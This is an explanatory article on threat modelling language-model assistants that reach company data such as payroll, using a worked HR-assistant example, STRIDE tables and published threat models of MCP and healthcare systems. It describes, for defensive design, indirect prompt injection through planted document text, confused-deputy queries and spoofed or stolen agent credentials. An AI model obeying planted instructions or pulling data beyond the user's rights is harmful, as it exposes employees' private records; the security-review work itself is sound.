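# Threat modelling of language models connected to company data stores, and the missing authentication it finds

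## What is connected to what when a language model reads company data?

Many companies now let staff ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, plain-language questions and get answers from company records such as HR policies, leave balances, payroll tables and sales figures. Microsoft sells an Employee Self-Service agent that does this for HR and IT questions. In May 2026 Workday, whose HR and finance software more than 11,500 organisations use, made its assistant available inside Microsoft 365 Copilot (Workday, 2026).

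The chat window is connected to company data through a chain of programs that pass requests to one another. Some requests end at an HR system and others at a data lake, a central store holding large amounts of raw and processed data from many of the company's systems. Each program that receives a request should be able to verify who sent it, but sometimes it has no way to do so. In threat modelling, engineers look for such gaps by examining the design. They draw the system, mark the places where trust changes, and ask what could go wrong at each of them.

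### The model itself connects to nothing

A language model receives text and produces text. It has no connection to the data lake, though people often speak of authentication "between the model and the data lake". Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own".

An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the tools. It sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, with each one's name, description and arguments. If the model requests a tool, the request is just structured text, such as the tool name "get leave balance" and an employee number. The orchestrator reads the request, performs the operation (a database query, say, or a call to another system) and sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model never receives the tool's code, only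 its description and results. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for its own models, with the code running "on the application side". A few tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, but even then the provider's software, not the model, opens the connection.

How the model authenticates to the data lake depends on which of the programs around it opens the connection, what credential that program presents, and whose rights the credential carries.

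### Two routes to the data

In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) compares two questions an employee might ask. The answer to "What is our company's return policy?" is written in a document, but a database has to compute the answer to "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?"

Most systems handle the policy question with retrieval-augmented generation. Ahead of time, a program cuts the company's documents into chunks, converts each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together) and stores the results in an index. When a question arrives, a retriever converts it in the same way and fetches the nearest chunks, which the orchestrator puts into the prompt. Before any text reaches the model, the system commonly controls access by filtering out documents the user may not read. Because the index is a copy, this filter can work only if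 the program copied the documents' permissions along with their text. The model reads everything the retriever fetches, including any instructions that someone has planted in a document. When the model follows those instructions, the attack is called indirect prompt injection.

The order count takes the other route. The model gets a description of the database's tables and writes a query, usually in SQL, the standard database language. A tool runs the query, and the model turns the returned rows into a sentence. Permissions are harder here because there is no document to allow or withhold. The system has to decide whether this user may ask about this customer, in this area of the business, and see this column. Ahmed argues that those decisions belong in ordinary software outside the model, since otherwise "every prompt change becomes a possible security regression".

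Ahmed also tested this in a small experiment. Two agents answered the same 21 questions on behalf of users in four roles, drawing on two invented data sources. One agent translated each question into a query and ran it. The other first put the request through a policy check and several validation steps. The direct agent broke the access rules seven times and the staged agent never did. On the questions that both chose to answer, each was 90% accurate. The violations are not very surprising, since the direct agent had no policy check. The equal accuracy is more informative because it suggests that the safer result came from the checks rather than from better SQL.

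Many systems use both SQL queries and document search. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents* describes a commercial product that generates SQL for tables, searches an index for documents, and combines the results. Its access depends on Snowflake's own privileges and on the "execution context" of each tool, which is the identity under which the tool runs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting tools to the orchestrator. Anthropic released it in November 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026) reports that Anthropic donated it about a year later to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. A company might put one in front of a database, with a single tool named "run query", and any application that uses MCP could then discover and call that tool. Model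 Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls this application the "host". The host is the same as the orchestrator, since it keeps the full conversation, coordinates the model and enforces security policy.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) that a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server starts as a subprocess of the host and stays within the same zone of trust, whereas a remote server is a network service and needs the same protections as any other web application. MCP has authorization rules for remote servers, but its developers acknowledge in the specification that the protocol "cannot enforce" its own security principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the server and the host.

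### Who is calling, and for whom

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, requires the caller to prove possession and control of something bound to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. An employee who signs in with a password and a code from a phone has authenticated. Authorization is the decision about whether that caller may do what it asks, and a system can't make that decision sensibly without knowing who the caller is. A payroll system that has authenticated a warehouse supervisor makes an authorization decision when it refuses to show them the finance director's salary.

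In a chain of programs, the caller at each link is usually another program, which can identify itself in two common ways.

An application can read company data through a service account or a delegated token. A service account is an identity that belongs to an application rather than a person, and it often has wide access. If an HR assistant fetches payslips through a service account, the account must be able to read everyone's payslip, because anyone might ask. A delegated token is a short-lived credential that lets the application act for one named user, within that user's rights, so the same assistant can fetch only the signed-in user's payslip. Microsoft's *Securely integrating with external systems* recommends delegated access for everything an employee does through its HR agent, from viewing a payslip to requesting leave. It reserves system accounts for jobs that concern no particular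 employee, such as copying the organisation chart overnight.

Microsoft's agent can connect to Workday through service accounts, which Workday calls integration system users, or by using the signed-in employee's identity on every call. Microsoft's *Set up the simplified Workday integration for Employee Self-Service* describes the second method, which is newer. Customers can keep the older setup, and Microsoft has set no deadline for switching.

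Standards for delegating access already exist. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens that grant limited access, and Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, specify how a program can request tokens that let it act for someone else. In a draft of that standard, Jones distinguishes impersonation, where the receiver treats the program as the user, from delegation, where the program keeps its own identity and the receiver can tell that an assistant made the request and on whose behalf. How to apply this to AI agents is less settled. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues, in the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, were still asking industry how to handle "on behalf of" requests and how to judge whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources.

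### What a threat model contains

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough. A threat model records the answers for one system.

Threat modellers normally show what is connected to what in a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's users, processes and data stores and the data that moves between them. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the method used at Microsoft. In its notation, a rectangle stands for a person or an outside system, a circle for a running program, a pair of parallel lines for a data store and an arrow for a data flow. For an employee who asks a chat application for a policy document, the diagram would show a rectangle for the employee,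 a circle for the application and a pair of lines for the document store, with an arrow between each one and the next.

A dotted line across an arrow marks a trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parts that should not trust each other without a check. Hernan and colleagues write that at such a boundary "you don't trust what's on the other side," and say these lines are perhaps the most subjective part of the drawing. An obvious example is the border between the public internet and a company's private network. Tufts' *Overview of Threat Modeling*, a university course page, adds less obvious ones, such as the borders between containers or between separate processes on one machine, and notes that calls across a boundary often need both authentication and authorization.

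To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced at Microsoft in *The threats to our products*. Each type of threat violates a property that the system should have.

| Threat | Property under attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's program poses as the chat application |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a leave policy on its way into the index |
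| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A manager changes a record, denies it, and no log can settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An answer includes a colleague's salary |
| Denial of service | Availability | One enormous query ties up the data lake |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary employee gains a payroll administrator's rights |

Hernan and colleagues' checklist applies all six threats to programs, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to flows and stores. Someone who checks a diagram arrow by arrow will therefore not consider spoofing, the threat that missing authentication allows, unless they also check the people and programs at either end. In their worked example, a system that collects sales figures, Hernan and colleagues find the problem indirectly, when examining the flow that carries the list of sales systems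 makes them realise that nobody has specified how the sales force will authenticate.

This method is not specific to AI, but applying it to AI systems requires some additions to the drawing. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends including the places where the system builds prompts, calls tools and takes in outside data, on the grounds that failures in AI systems often occur where components meet rather than inside any one of them.

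### An HR assistant with nine flows

Suppose a company of 8,000 employees has built an HR assistant. Staff use a chat page on the internal website to ask about leave, benefits and pay, and managers also ask for figures about their teams. An outside provider hosts the language model. The company runs everything else, including a data lake that holds payroll alongside sales and logistics data, and an HR system that keeps each employee's record and leave balance. The assistant's SQL tool is a separate, small MCP server.

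| Flow | From → to | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Employee → chat application | The question as typed |
| F2 | Chat application → orchestrator | The question and the conversation so far |
| F3 | Orchestrator → hosted model | The prompt, tool descriptions and tool results |
| F4 | Orchestrator → document index | A search for matching HR documents |
| F5 | Orchestrator → SQL tool | A query that the model has written |
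| F6 | SQL tool → data lake with payroll | The same query, for execution |
| F7 | Orchestrator → HR system | A request to read or change an employee's record |
| F8 | Nightly job → document index | Fresh copies of HR documents |
| F9 | Orchestrator → log store | Questions, tool calls and answers |

Each number covers a request and any response to it, and the side that opens the connection comes first. Hernan and colleagues advise showing a reader and a writer for every store, so the full drawing also includes unnumbered connections for the payroll system that writes to the data lake and the support engineers who read the logs.

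An employee asks how many days of leave they have left and whether they can carry them over. The question travels along F1 and F2 to the orchestrator, which sends it to the model over F3. The model requests two tools. The orchestrator searches the index for the carry-over policy (F4), fetches the leave balance from the HR system (F7), and returns both results to the model over F3. The model sends back a finished answer, which returns to the employee over F2 and F1. A copy of the exchange goes to the log store (F9). If a manager asks what the team's overtime cost last quarter, the model writes SQL instead, and the request runs through F5 and F6. The nightly job on F8 runs separately from both exchanges and puts documents such as the carry-over policy in the index.

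### Three faults that share a name

Engineers tend to say "missing authentication" for three different faults, and the repair for one can leave the others in place.

The simplest fault is a missing authentication interface, where the receiver cannot check who is calling, so anyone who can reach its network address gets an answer. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this fault in *CWE-306* as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function". GCVE's copy of the *CWE-306* entry warns that developers sometimes secure the main channel but open a second one, which they assume only authorized parties can reach. Zhou and colleagues found a live case, an MCP server in front of a customer database. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had put no authentication on it, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses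 and phone numbers.

A receiver may also identify the application but not the user. The store requires a credential, and the application presents a valid one, typically for a service account. But the store cannot apply the rights of the person who asked, so it relies on the application to request only what that person may see. If someone can induce the application to request more, it becomes a confused deputy, a program with wide authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Microsoft also points out that the audit trail for a shared account does not show which user was behind an action.

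The last fault, and the easiest to mistake for a working control, is that the receiver accepts the user named in a request without proof. The name is perhaps in a header or in one of the tool's arguments. The logs show individual employees' names, so access appears to be tied to each user. But a caller who changes employee number 4417 to 4418 gets the next person's payslip. Language models make this fault easier to introduce because they write the tool's arguments. If the employee number is one of those arguments, the receiver is taking the user's identity from generated text.

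A team can pass through all three while trying to fix a single connection. It finds an open port and requires an API key (a fixed secret that the calling program sends), which shuts out strangers but identifies only the calling application. The team then adds a field for the employee number so that the store can filter by user, but nothing verifies that the number belongs to the person making the request.

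## Where do published threat models draw the trust boundaries?

The drawing of the HR assistant has nine numbered arrows but no trust boundaries yet. Reviewers concentrate on the arrows that cross a boundary, so the position of the boundaries largely determines which connections they check for authentication. Four published threat models of similar systems put the boundaries in different places, especially between the language model and the company's data.

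### Access control that stops at the model

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists interested in AI security, published an early threat model in 2023 with three trust boundaries, labelled TB01 to TB03. AI Village assumed that the application controls who may use the model, but that nothing controls access between the model and the internal components behind it. Finding VULN07 concerns access between the model and those components. If the HR assistant worked that way, employees would have to sign in to the chat page, but the data lake would answer any query that reached it. An employee who got the model to write the right query could read the whole payroll.

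Assuming that the inner checks are absent is pessimistic but a sensible starting point, because reviewers then have to find the checks before relying on them, when they might otherwise never look.

### One identity service, two kinds of caller

Microsoft's security plan for Retail-mart, a fictional retail chain with a chatbot, is more detailed. A backend application receives the user's question, determines what the user wants and sends the request to a routing service, which passes it to a search bot. The bot searches an index, sends the matches to a language model to summarise and returns the answer. A table lists the transport protocol, data sensitivity, and authentication and authorization methods for each of ten numbered flows, so a connection without authentication should show up as an empty cell.

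All ten authentication cells contain the same entry, Entra ID, which is Microsoft's identity service. On flow 1, Entra ID identifies the person who signs in to the chatbot, but on flow 5, where the search bot queries the index, it identifies the bot.

The bot does this with a managed identity, a kind of service account. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, manages the account's credentials, so developers have no password to store. An administrator gives the identity a role called Search Index Data Reader, which lets the bot read the index. According to the plan's notes on flow 5, roles of this kind cannot limit search results user by user. As a workaround, Microsoft suggests security filters that remove documents the user should not see.

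Suppose the HR assistant uses the same arrangement on F4, and its index holds both the leave policy and a guide to salary bands that only managers may read. An ordinary employee asks what people one grade up earn. The orchestrator presents its managed identity, and the index confirms that identity and its reader role, which covers both documents. The salary guide stays out of the results only if the orchestrator adds a filter to the search, such as "only documents open to all staff". The index applies whatever filter it receives, but it cannot check whether the filter suits the person who asked. If a developer forgets the filter in one part of the code, the search still succeeds and the guide goes into the prompt.

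Flow 5 is authenticated, but the authentication does not identify the user to the index. Microsoft states this in the notes, but a reviewer who checked only that the authentication column was filled in would miss it.

The plan also requires every service inside the Azure trust boundary to verify who sent each request, even if the sender is on the same network. Oddly, Microsoft lists this rule among the mitigations for denial of service, the eighth of eleven threats. It doesn't list missing authentication as a separate threat, and it doesn't list the search index as an asset affected by any of the eleven, though it lists the service that queries the index under several. A team that worked only from the threat list could protect the bot thoroughly and give little thought to the data store behind it.

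### Eight zones in a medical assistant

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE to an assistant that answers medical questions from patients and doctors. An orchestrator fetches the patient's records, consults outside sources such as a translation service, and sends prompts to the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the design from openCHA, an open-source health agent, but they host the model themselves instead of calling an outside provider.

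One published threat model draws eight trust boundaries. Seven separately enclose the users, the outside sources, the repository that supplies new model versions, the orchestrator, the model, the software that manages model versions, and the logs. The eighth encloses both the patient database and the healthcare platform that serves it. A request for patient data therefore crosses from the orchestrator's zone into the platform's, while the model is in a third zone.

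Separating the model from the orchestrator revealed that the model and the Task Planner, the part of the orchestrator that writes prompts, lack mutual authentication, in which each side verifies the other. An attacker could therefore impersonate the planner and send the model malicious prompts.

This finding also depended on the symbol they chose for the model. They drew it as a process because it actively handles requests, which kept spoofing on the list of threats. They had considered drawing it as a data store, which would have excluded spoofing and elevation of privilege in their version of STRIDE. If they had called the model through a provider's API, as the HR assistant does, they would have drawn it as an outside entity and looked mainly at spoofing and repudiation.

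Nagaraja and Bahsi treat the components inside each boundary as trusted and generally leave them out of the analysis. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), they go further and assume that flows within a boundary are secure "due to mutual trust". These flows include the connection between the healthcare platform and the patient database.

For lack of space, the 2025 paper also presents analysis of only four of the 49 elements in the diagram, 33 of which are data flows. Only one of the four is a data flow, and it runs from the user to the web application. The diagram shows the boundary around the patient records, but the paper does not include a worked analysis of any flow that crosses it.

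In the 2026 study, Nagaraja and Bahsi return to the inside of the orchestrator with an attack tree, which starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Here the goal is to interfere with medical procedures. One branch runs through the orchestrator, where weak API authentication is among several conditions that can each let an attacker insert malicious tasks. They rate this branch at 2 to 3 out of 5 for likelihood, against 4 for prompt injection, partly because the attacker often needs a foothold in the internal network first. Still, the branch includes a weakness in internal traffic that the boundary rule had excluded by assumption. They also name the leakage of patient records as an attacker's goal, but publish the detailed assessment only for medical procedures.

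### A checkpoint at every component

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into five components: the host with its client, the model, the MCP server, the data stores, and the authorization server that issues access tokens. It treats each boundary between them as a "validation checkpoint", so that an attacker who takes over one component does not automatically gain control of the next.

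They found 57 threats and scored them with DREAD, which adds up five ratings from 0 to 10: how much damage an attack would do, how easily an attacker could repeat it, how easily they could carry it out, how many users it would affect, and how easily someone could discover the weakness. A total of 40 or more counts as critical, and 25 to 39 as high. Three of the threats directly concern access to company data.

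| Threat | Damage | Repeatability | Ease of attack | Users affected | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated access to the MCP server | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 44 |
| Confused deputy at the MCP server | 10 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 42 |
| Insufficient access control at the data store | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

The data store gets the highest possible ratings for damage and affected users, yet its total is 19 points below the open server's. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two zeros, which it received because Huang and colleagues judged the weakness at the store hard to discover and an attack on it hard to repeat. Those ratings are reasonable if the attacker has to find the store first, but less so if an MCP server without authentication stands in front of it, because anyone who finds the server can then send queries through it as often as they like.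 DREAD scores each threat separately, so the store's total of 25 does not reflect this combination.

The scores are also judgements, based on the researchers' own understanding and an existing ranking of MCP vulnerabilities. They are a reasonable guide to what to look at first, but the gap between 44 and 42 means very little.

A threat model can draw a trust boundary at the data store without covering how the store identifies its callers. Huang and colleagues list ten threats to data stores and tools, but spoofing is not among them. The closest is the access-control threat, described only as weak protection that permits unauthorized access. Hernan and colleagues' older checklist also omits spoofing for data stores and data flows.

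### The same assistant, drawn four ways

The placement of trust boundaries matters. For example, suppose F5, the connection from the HR assistant's orchestrator to its SQL tool, requires no credentials because the developers thought of the tool as internal. Any machine on the company network could then query the tool and get payroll rows back.

A reviewer who follows the healthcare studies' rule and examines only the flows that cross a boundary may miss this fault, depending on where the diagram places the boundaries.

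| How the reviewer draws the zones | Flows that cross a boundary | Flows left unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the company runs is one zone | F1, F3 | F2, F4 to F9 |
| The SQL tool shares a zone with the orchestrator; every other component has its own | All except F5 | F5 |
| The SQL tool shares a zone with the data lake; every other component has its own | All except F6 | F6 |
| Every component has its own zone | F1 to F9 | None |

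A single company zone contains everything except the model and the employee's browser, because the company runs the rest. Drawing the boundary this way leaves seven of the nine flows out of the review, including both steps between the orchestrator and the data lake. The reviewer would study the connection to the model provider closely but miss the data lake connection, which exposes the payroll.

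The third drawing is closest to the healthcare model, which puts the patient database in the same zone as the platform that serves it. The drawing would show the open SQL tool but hide F6, where the tool may well be using a service account that can read everyone's pay.

The assistant is identical in all four drawings, so when a reviewer merges two zones, the threat between them is left out of the review but remains in the system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes a different case, in which the system itself changes. It reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences, applied STRIDE to four kinds of LLM system, and found that design choices, such as whether the model can reach outside resources, can raise or lower the severity of a threat and sometimes remove it altogether.

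Microsoft's rule for Retail-mart avoids the problem by requiring each service to authenticate its callers wherever they are, an approach security engineers call zero trust. Under that rule, the SQL tool must authenticate the orchestrator, and the data lake must authenticate the SQL tool, even if a reviewer has drawn all three in one zone. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes the same position on AI agents. In its *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the Orchideas Framework*, an MCP server does not unconditionally accept an agent's claim about its identity, even inside the architecture.

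The healthcare rule also has some merit. Reviewing 33 flows takes time, and a check between two functions in one running program would achieve little, since an attacker who controls one probably controls the other. The rule becomes dangerous when a zone contains separate programs that accept connections over a network, as in the case of the exposed customer database that Zhou and colleagues found. Before skipping the flows in a zone, a reviewer would have to establish that nothing outside the zone can connect to its components.

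### Does AI dissolve the boundaries?

In February 2026 Microsoft argued that conventional software has clear trust boundaries, but that AI systems "collapse these boundaries" by blending data, tools, APIs and agents into a single platform. In its view, this makes it hard to enforce sensitivity labels and rules that restrict data to a particular purpose.

The reason, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains, is that traditional software handles untrusted input as data, whereas a language model receives instructions and content in one stream and may act on either. A prompt in the HR assistant can contain the company's rules for the assistant, an employee's question, a leave policy and several rows of payroll data. Once the orchestrator has joined them, nothing reliably keeps them apart. The model may follow a sentence in the leave policy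 as if it were one of the company's rules, and a salary figure in the prompt no longer has a database permission attached.

Two years earlier, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security firm NCC Group, had concluded instead that the blending of functions in a model "should not dissuade system architects from enforcing trust boundaries" with controls they already know. The analysis treats the model as a potential attacker. Its main example is a set of protected records behind a backend API that both the language model's side of the application and an ordinary user interface can call. If the model can obtain records that the user interface would refuse to show, an attacker will use the model to get them.

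This leads nccdavid to two rules. Developers should treat any internal API the model can use as if it were public, with proper authentication and authorization. They should also restrict the model to what its current user may access. In the HR assistant, the data lake would then reject a query for the finance director's salary even if the model wrote it and the orchestrator passed it on.

This reply is convincing for the data store. However mixed up the prompt's contents are, an ordinary program opens the connection that carries the query to the data lake, and the lake can require a credential before it answers. Microsoft's threat modelling guidance is compatible with this. Microsoft accepts that data and control paths blur in AI systems, but still tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions at the design stage. It also treats prompt assembly as a separate security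 boundary. On the HR assistant's drawing, that would add a line inside the orchestrator, where search results and database rows enter the prompt.

Authentication can show the data lake which program sent a query, and perhaps for which employee, but not whether the employee wanted the query or a planted instruction caused it. nccdavid suggests splitting the work between two models. One takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text and has no access to confidential functions. If the user asks for a summary of product reviews, the first model leaves a placeholder in its answer, and ordinary code replaces it with the second model's summary. A malicious review can spoil the summary but cannot make the first model call a tool. This separation works well for text that only has to be displayed, but it is harder to maintain when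 the assistant has to decide its next step from a document's contents, and nccdavid does not present it as a universal solution.

The Cloud Security Alliance organises the review differently, by layers of the system. Its MAESTRO framework began with seven layers, and *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which it released for open peer review in June, has ten. The Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the architecture behind them, which runs from infrastructure and knowledge through the execution of tasks to governance. In the new version, identity management spans the other layers, so a team has to consider it throughout the system and not only where users sign in. But the framework describes layers rather than individual connections, so the team still has to work out what "identity" means for F5 and for F6.

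OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, also recommends putting the checks close to the data. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) lists seventeen threats to AI agents and calls for a zero-trust model when agents use company systems. Its example of a confused deputy is an agent that is allowed to run database queries but does not properly validate the user's input and credentials.

OWASP also warns about the theft of an agent's own identity. The thief can then call the company's APIs directly, without going through the chat interface or its safeguards. In the HR assistant, someone with the SQL tool's credential could query the data lake from their own program. The prompt's instructions and the orchestrator's filters would not apply, leaving only the checks at the data lake.

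## How does a reviewer find authentication that is not there?

A trust boundary drawn across F5 marks the connection between the HR assistant's orchestrator and its SQL tool as worth examining. The fault is that the SQL tool doesn't check its callers. A data flow diagram doesn't show this, because the arrow would look the same if the tool did.

Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, trace the problem to the notation, which has five symbols but none for a security control. In their example, a hospital system copies patient records to a cloud service. An outside service calls the cloud service with an API key, but the key appears only in an arrow's label, and the diagram has no place to show who checks it. At best, a team records such details separately as assumptions, and at worst, according to Sion and colleagues, they exist only in people's heads. One engineer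 may then assume that the SQL tool requires a credential while another assumes that a firewall blocks outsiders, and both will accept the diagram.

Trust boundaries are ambiguous too. Sion and colleagues found that teams use the same dotted line for a change in privilege, for an assumption about where the attacker is, and for machines that share a local network. If someone draws a line around the company network just to show where the machines are, a later reader may conclude that everything inside it is safe.

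Ordinary testing rarely finds missing authentication, because every legitimate request still succeeds without it. Automated code analysis does little better, and MITRE rates its effectiveness against this weakness as limited. Some functions are meant to be open to everyone, so a program that reports every absent check will raise false alarms. MITRE rates the effectiveness of design review as "High".

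The reviewer therefore needs a record that makes missing authentication visible. A table with one row per data flow and a cell for each part of the authentication check is enough, because a missing part leaves its cell empty.

### List every flow, including the dull ones

Diagrams tend to cover what happens when a user asks a question. The reviewer also has to list scheduled jobs, logs, caches, backups and administrators' tools.

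Hernan and colleagues' rule that every store needs a reader and a writer helps a reviewer find omissions. Applying it to the document index leads the reviewer to the nightly job on F8. Hernan and colleagues also warn against "psychokinesis", an arrow that runs straight from a person to a disk with no program in between. A support engineer must use some program to read the assistant's logs, and that program needs a row in the table.

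Logs are worth the effort of checking. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, by the security firm Intrinsec, collects 36 public cases. Two involved leaks through logs, transcripts and similar records, and both were real incidents rather than research demonstrations. Four more involved assistants or connectors with excessive permissions. Intrinsec chose the most notable reports, so these counts don't measure how common each problem is.

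Caches are easier to forget. Suppose the orchestrator saves recent answers and looks them up by the wording of the question. If two employees ask "How many days of leave do I have left?", the second gets the first one's balance. The second request never reaches the HR system, so even a perfect check there wouldn't prevent this.

Hernan and colleagues suggest merging similar elements that share a technology and a trust boundary, which can hide the fault on F5. Merging is sensible for ten identical web servers, but if a reviewer merges the orchestrator and the SQL tool because one team wrote both, F5 disappears from the drawing.

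Hernan and colleagues describe a related difficulty in their sales-reporting example. They advise spending less effort on the flow between a program and its database, which is inside a single trust boundary, than on data arriving from salespeople's laptops. Then they notice that the diagram assumes the program and the database are on the same machine. If the database is elsewhere, they write, the connection probably faces much the same threats as the laptops' connection. A reviewer can catch this sort of mistake by comparing the diagram with the running system, for instance with its firewall rules and the network ports on which its programs accept connections.

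Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary data flow diagrams can include language models and MCP servers without new symbols, and that STRIDE still applies to the whole system. His checklist, which gives the paper its name, covers the extra threats in the language-model parts. He also describes a student who called a diagram made by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, a topic the class had already discussed.

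### Record six things about each one

For every flow, the reviewer records the caller, the receiver, the credential the caller presents, who verifies it, whose identity it carries, and the most the receiver could return or change.

The entry for who verifies the credential should name a program and describe what it does. Microsoft does this for flow 2 in its Retail-mart plan, where the bot service validates a token and rejects the request if the token is invalid. For flow 3, Microsoft lists two ways for the bots to authenticate each other, tokens or certificates, without saying which one they use. That is acceptable for a fictional shop, but someone reviewing a running system would have to mark the cell as unanswered.

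Identity needs its own column because a valid credential may identify only the application. If the data lake verifies the SQL tool's password, the reviewer writes "SQL tool" in that column, not the name of the employee who asked the question. If an employee number arrives without proof, the reviewer marks it "unverified".

The last entry depends on everything the receiver is able to do, even if it normally does less. An assistant may only ever have requested one payslip at a time, but Shostack notes that models running with a set of credentials "can do what those credentials can do". Likewise, according to MITRE, a caller who reaches an unprotected function essentially gains that function's level of privilege. The SQL tool stores no payroll data but can fetch it from the data lake, so the reviewer has to follow the chain of access to its end before filling in the cell for F5.

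A reviewer can check the flow table against a list of the system's secrets. A password that matches no row in the table probably belongs to a connection the reviewer has missed. Microsoft's plan includes a blank template for the list, with columns for where each secret is stored, how it reaches the programs that use it and how often the team replaces it.

### Answers that amount to a blank

An empty cell is easy to spot. More troublesome are cells that someone has filled with an answer to a different question.

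"Internal network only" specifies where callers are but not who they are. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source industry body, lists "the collapse of perimeter-based trust models" among the conditions that shape access control in cloud systems. Its *Identity and Access Management Whitepaper* (2026) calls for ensuring that only authenticated users and workloads (running programs) can perform authorized actions. MITRE also warns that data can lose the protection of an internal network when a company moves it to the cloud. A tool that was hard to reach may be on the internet a few days later without any change to its code.

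For this reason a reviewer should record the answer as a fault even if the firewall currently works. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard supports this. Its item 1.2.2, listed in Cornucopia's *Authentication Architecture*, requires authentication between application components, "including APIs, middleware and data layers", though only at the standard's two higher levels. The item number comes from an older edition. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* shows that version 5.0.0 has a different set of chapters, so a reviewer who cites the item should also give the edition.

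"It uses TLS" is another common answer. TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with https, normally proves the server's identity to the caller. The server can identify the caller only if the caller also presents a certificate or some other credential. "The chat page checks that" is also not enough, because an attacker can alter the page's requests or send requests without using the page. MITRE advises repeating on the server any check that runs on the user's side.

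Sometimes a receiver requires a login, but a very weak one. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) lists insufficient authentication among the ways an attacker could achieve spoofing, and includes under it empty credentials, guest accounts, predictable or factory-set passwords, and systems that let the caller choose an older, weaker login method. In several of these cases an engineer could truthfully say that the system "has authentication", so the reviewer should ask to see what type of credential it uses and where that credential came from.

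Under MITRE's definition, a blank is a fault only if the function needs a provable user identity or consumes significant resources. A small tool that returns the dates of public holidays may do neither. The reviewer can leave it without authentication but should write down why, since someone may later extend the tool to return staff birthdays.

### Why checking each element can miss the fault

Once the table is filled in, the reviewer can apply STRIDE in two ways, which differ in what the reviewer looks at.

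In STRIDE per element, the reviewer takes each person, program, store and flow in turn and considers the threats that apply to that type of element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* reports that people with relatively little training can produce competent threat models this way. The method also yields many threats, at least 18 for one tiny diagram, though Microsoft expects most of them to be unimportant.

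The HR assistant has two outside parties (the employee and the hosted model), five programs (the chat application, orchestrator, SQL tool, HR system and nightly job), three stores (the document index, data lake and log store) and nine flows. Hernan and colleagues' checklist assigns two threats to each outside party, six to each program and three to each store or flow, so the total is

2 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 70.

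Spoofing accounts for seven of the 70, one for each outside party and each program, so the question "Could something pose as the orchestrator?" comes up only once. But the orchestrator opens five connections, and the answer depends on the receiver. The model provider requires an API key, while the SQL tool accepts connections from anyone. A reviewer who thinks only of the model provider will answer "no, there's a key" and miss the SQL tool.

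*Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, an earlier paper by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues from the same research group, describes this problem in general terms. An element with several flows can face a different threat on each one, and a reviewer who considers the element alone may miss some of them. The reviewer can instead go through the interactions, each consisting of a source, a flow and a destination. For F5, the reviewer would then ask whether something could pose as the orchestrator *to the SQL tool*.

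This change also shows which program needs fixing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Spoofing (STRIDE)* explains that if a threat report lists "Spoofing of Source A" on a flow from A to B, B should authenticate A. On F5, the SQL tool should authenticate the orchestrator. The reviewer should also ask whether the orchestrator authenticates the SQL tool, since a program posing as the SQL tool could collect the orchestrator's queries and send back false results.

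Checking each interaction also covers data stores, which the per-element checklists exempt from spoofing. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* says that a store "simply holds data" and so has no privilege level to elevate. That description fits a file on a disk, but a data lake has accounts and roles and controls which queries it answers. One of MITRE's examples of missing authentication is a set of 86 cloud storage buckets that the company PeopleGIS operated for US municipalities. Anyone could open the 1.6 million files in them, including tax documents and pictures of driving licences, without logging in.

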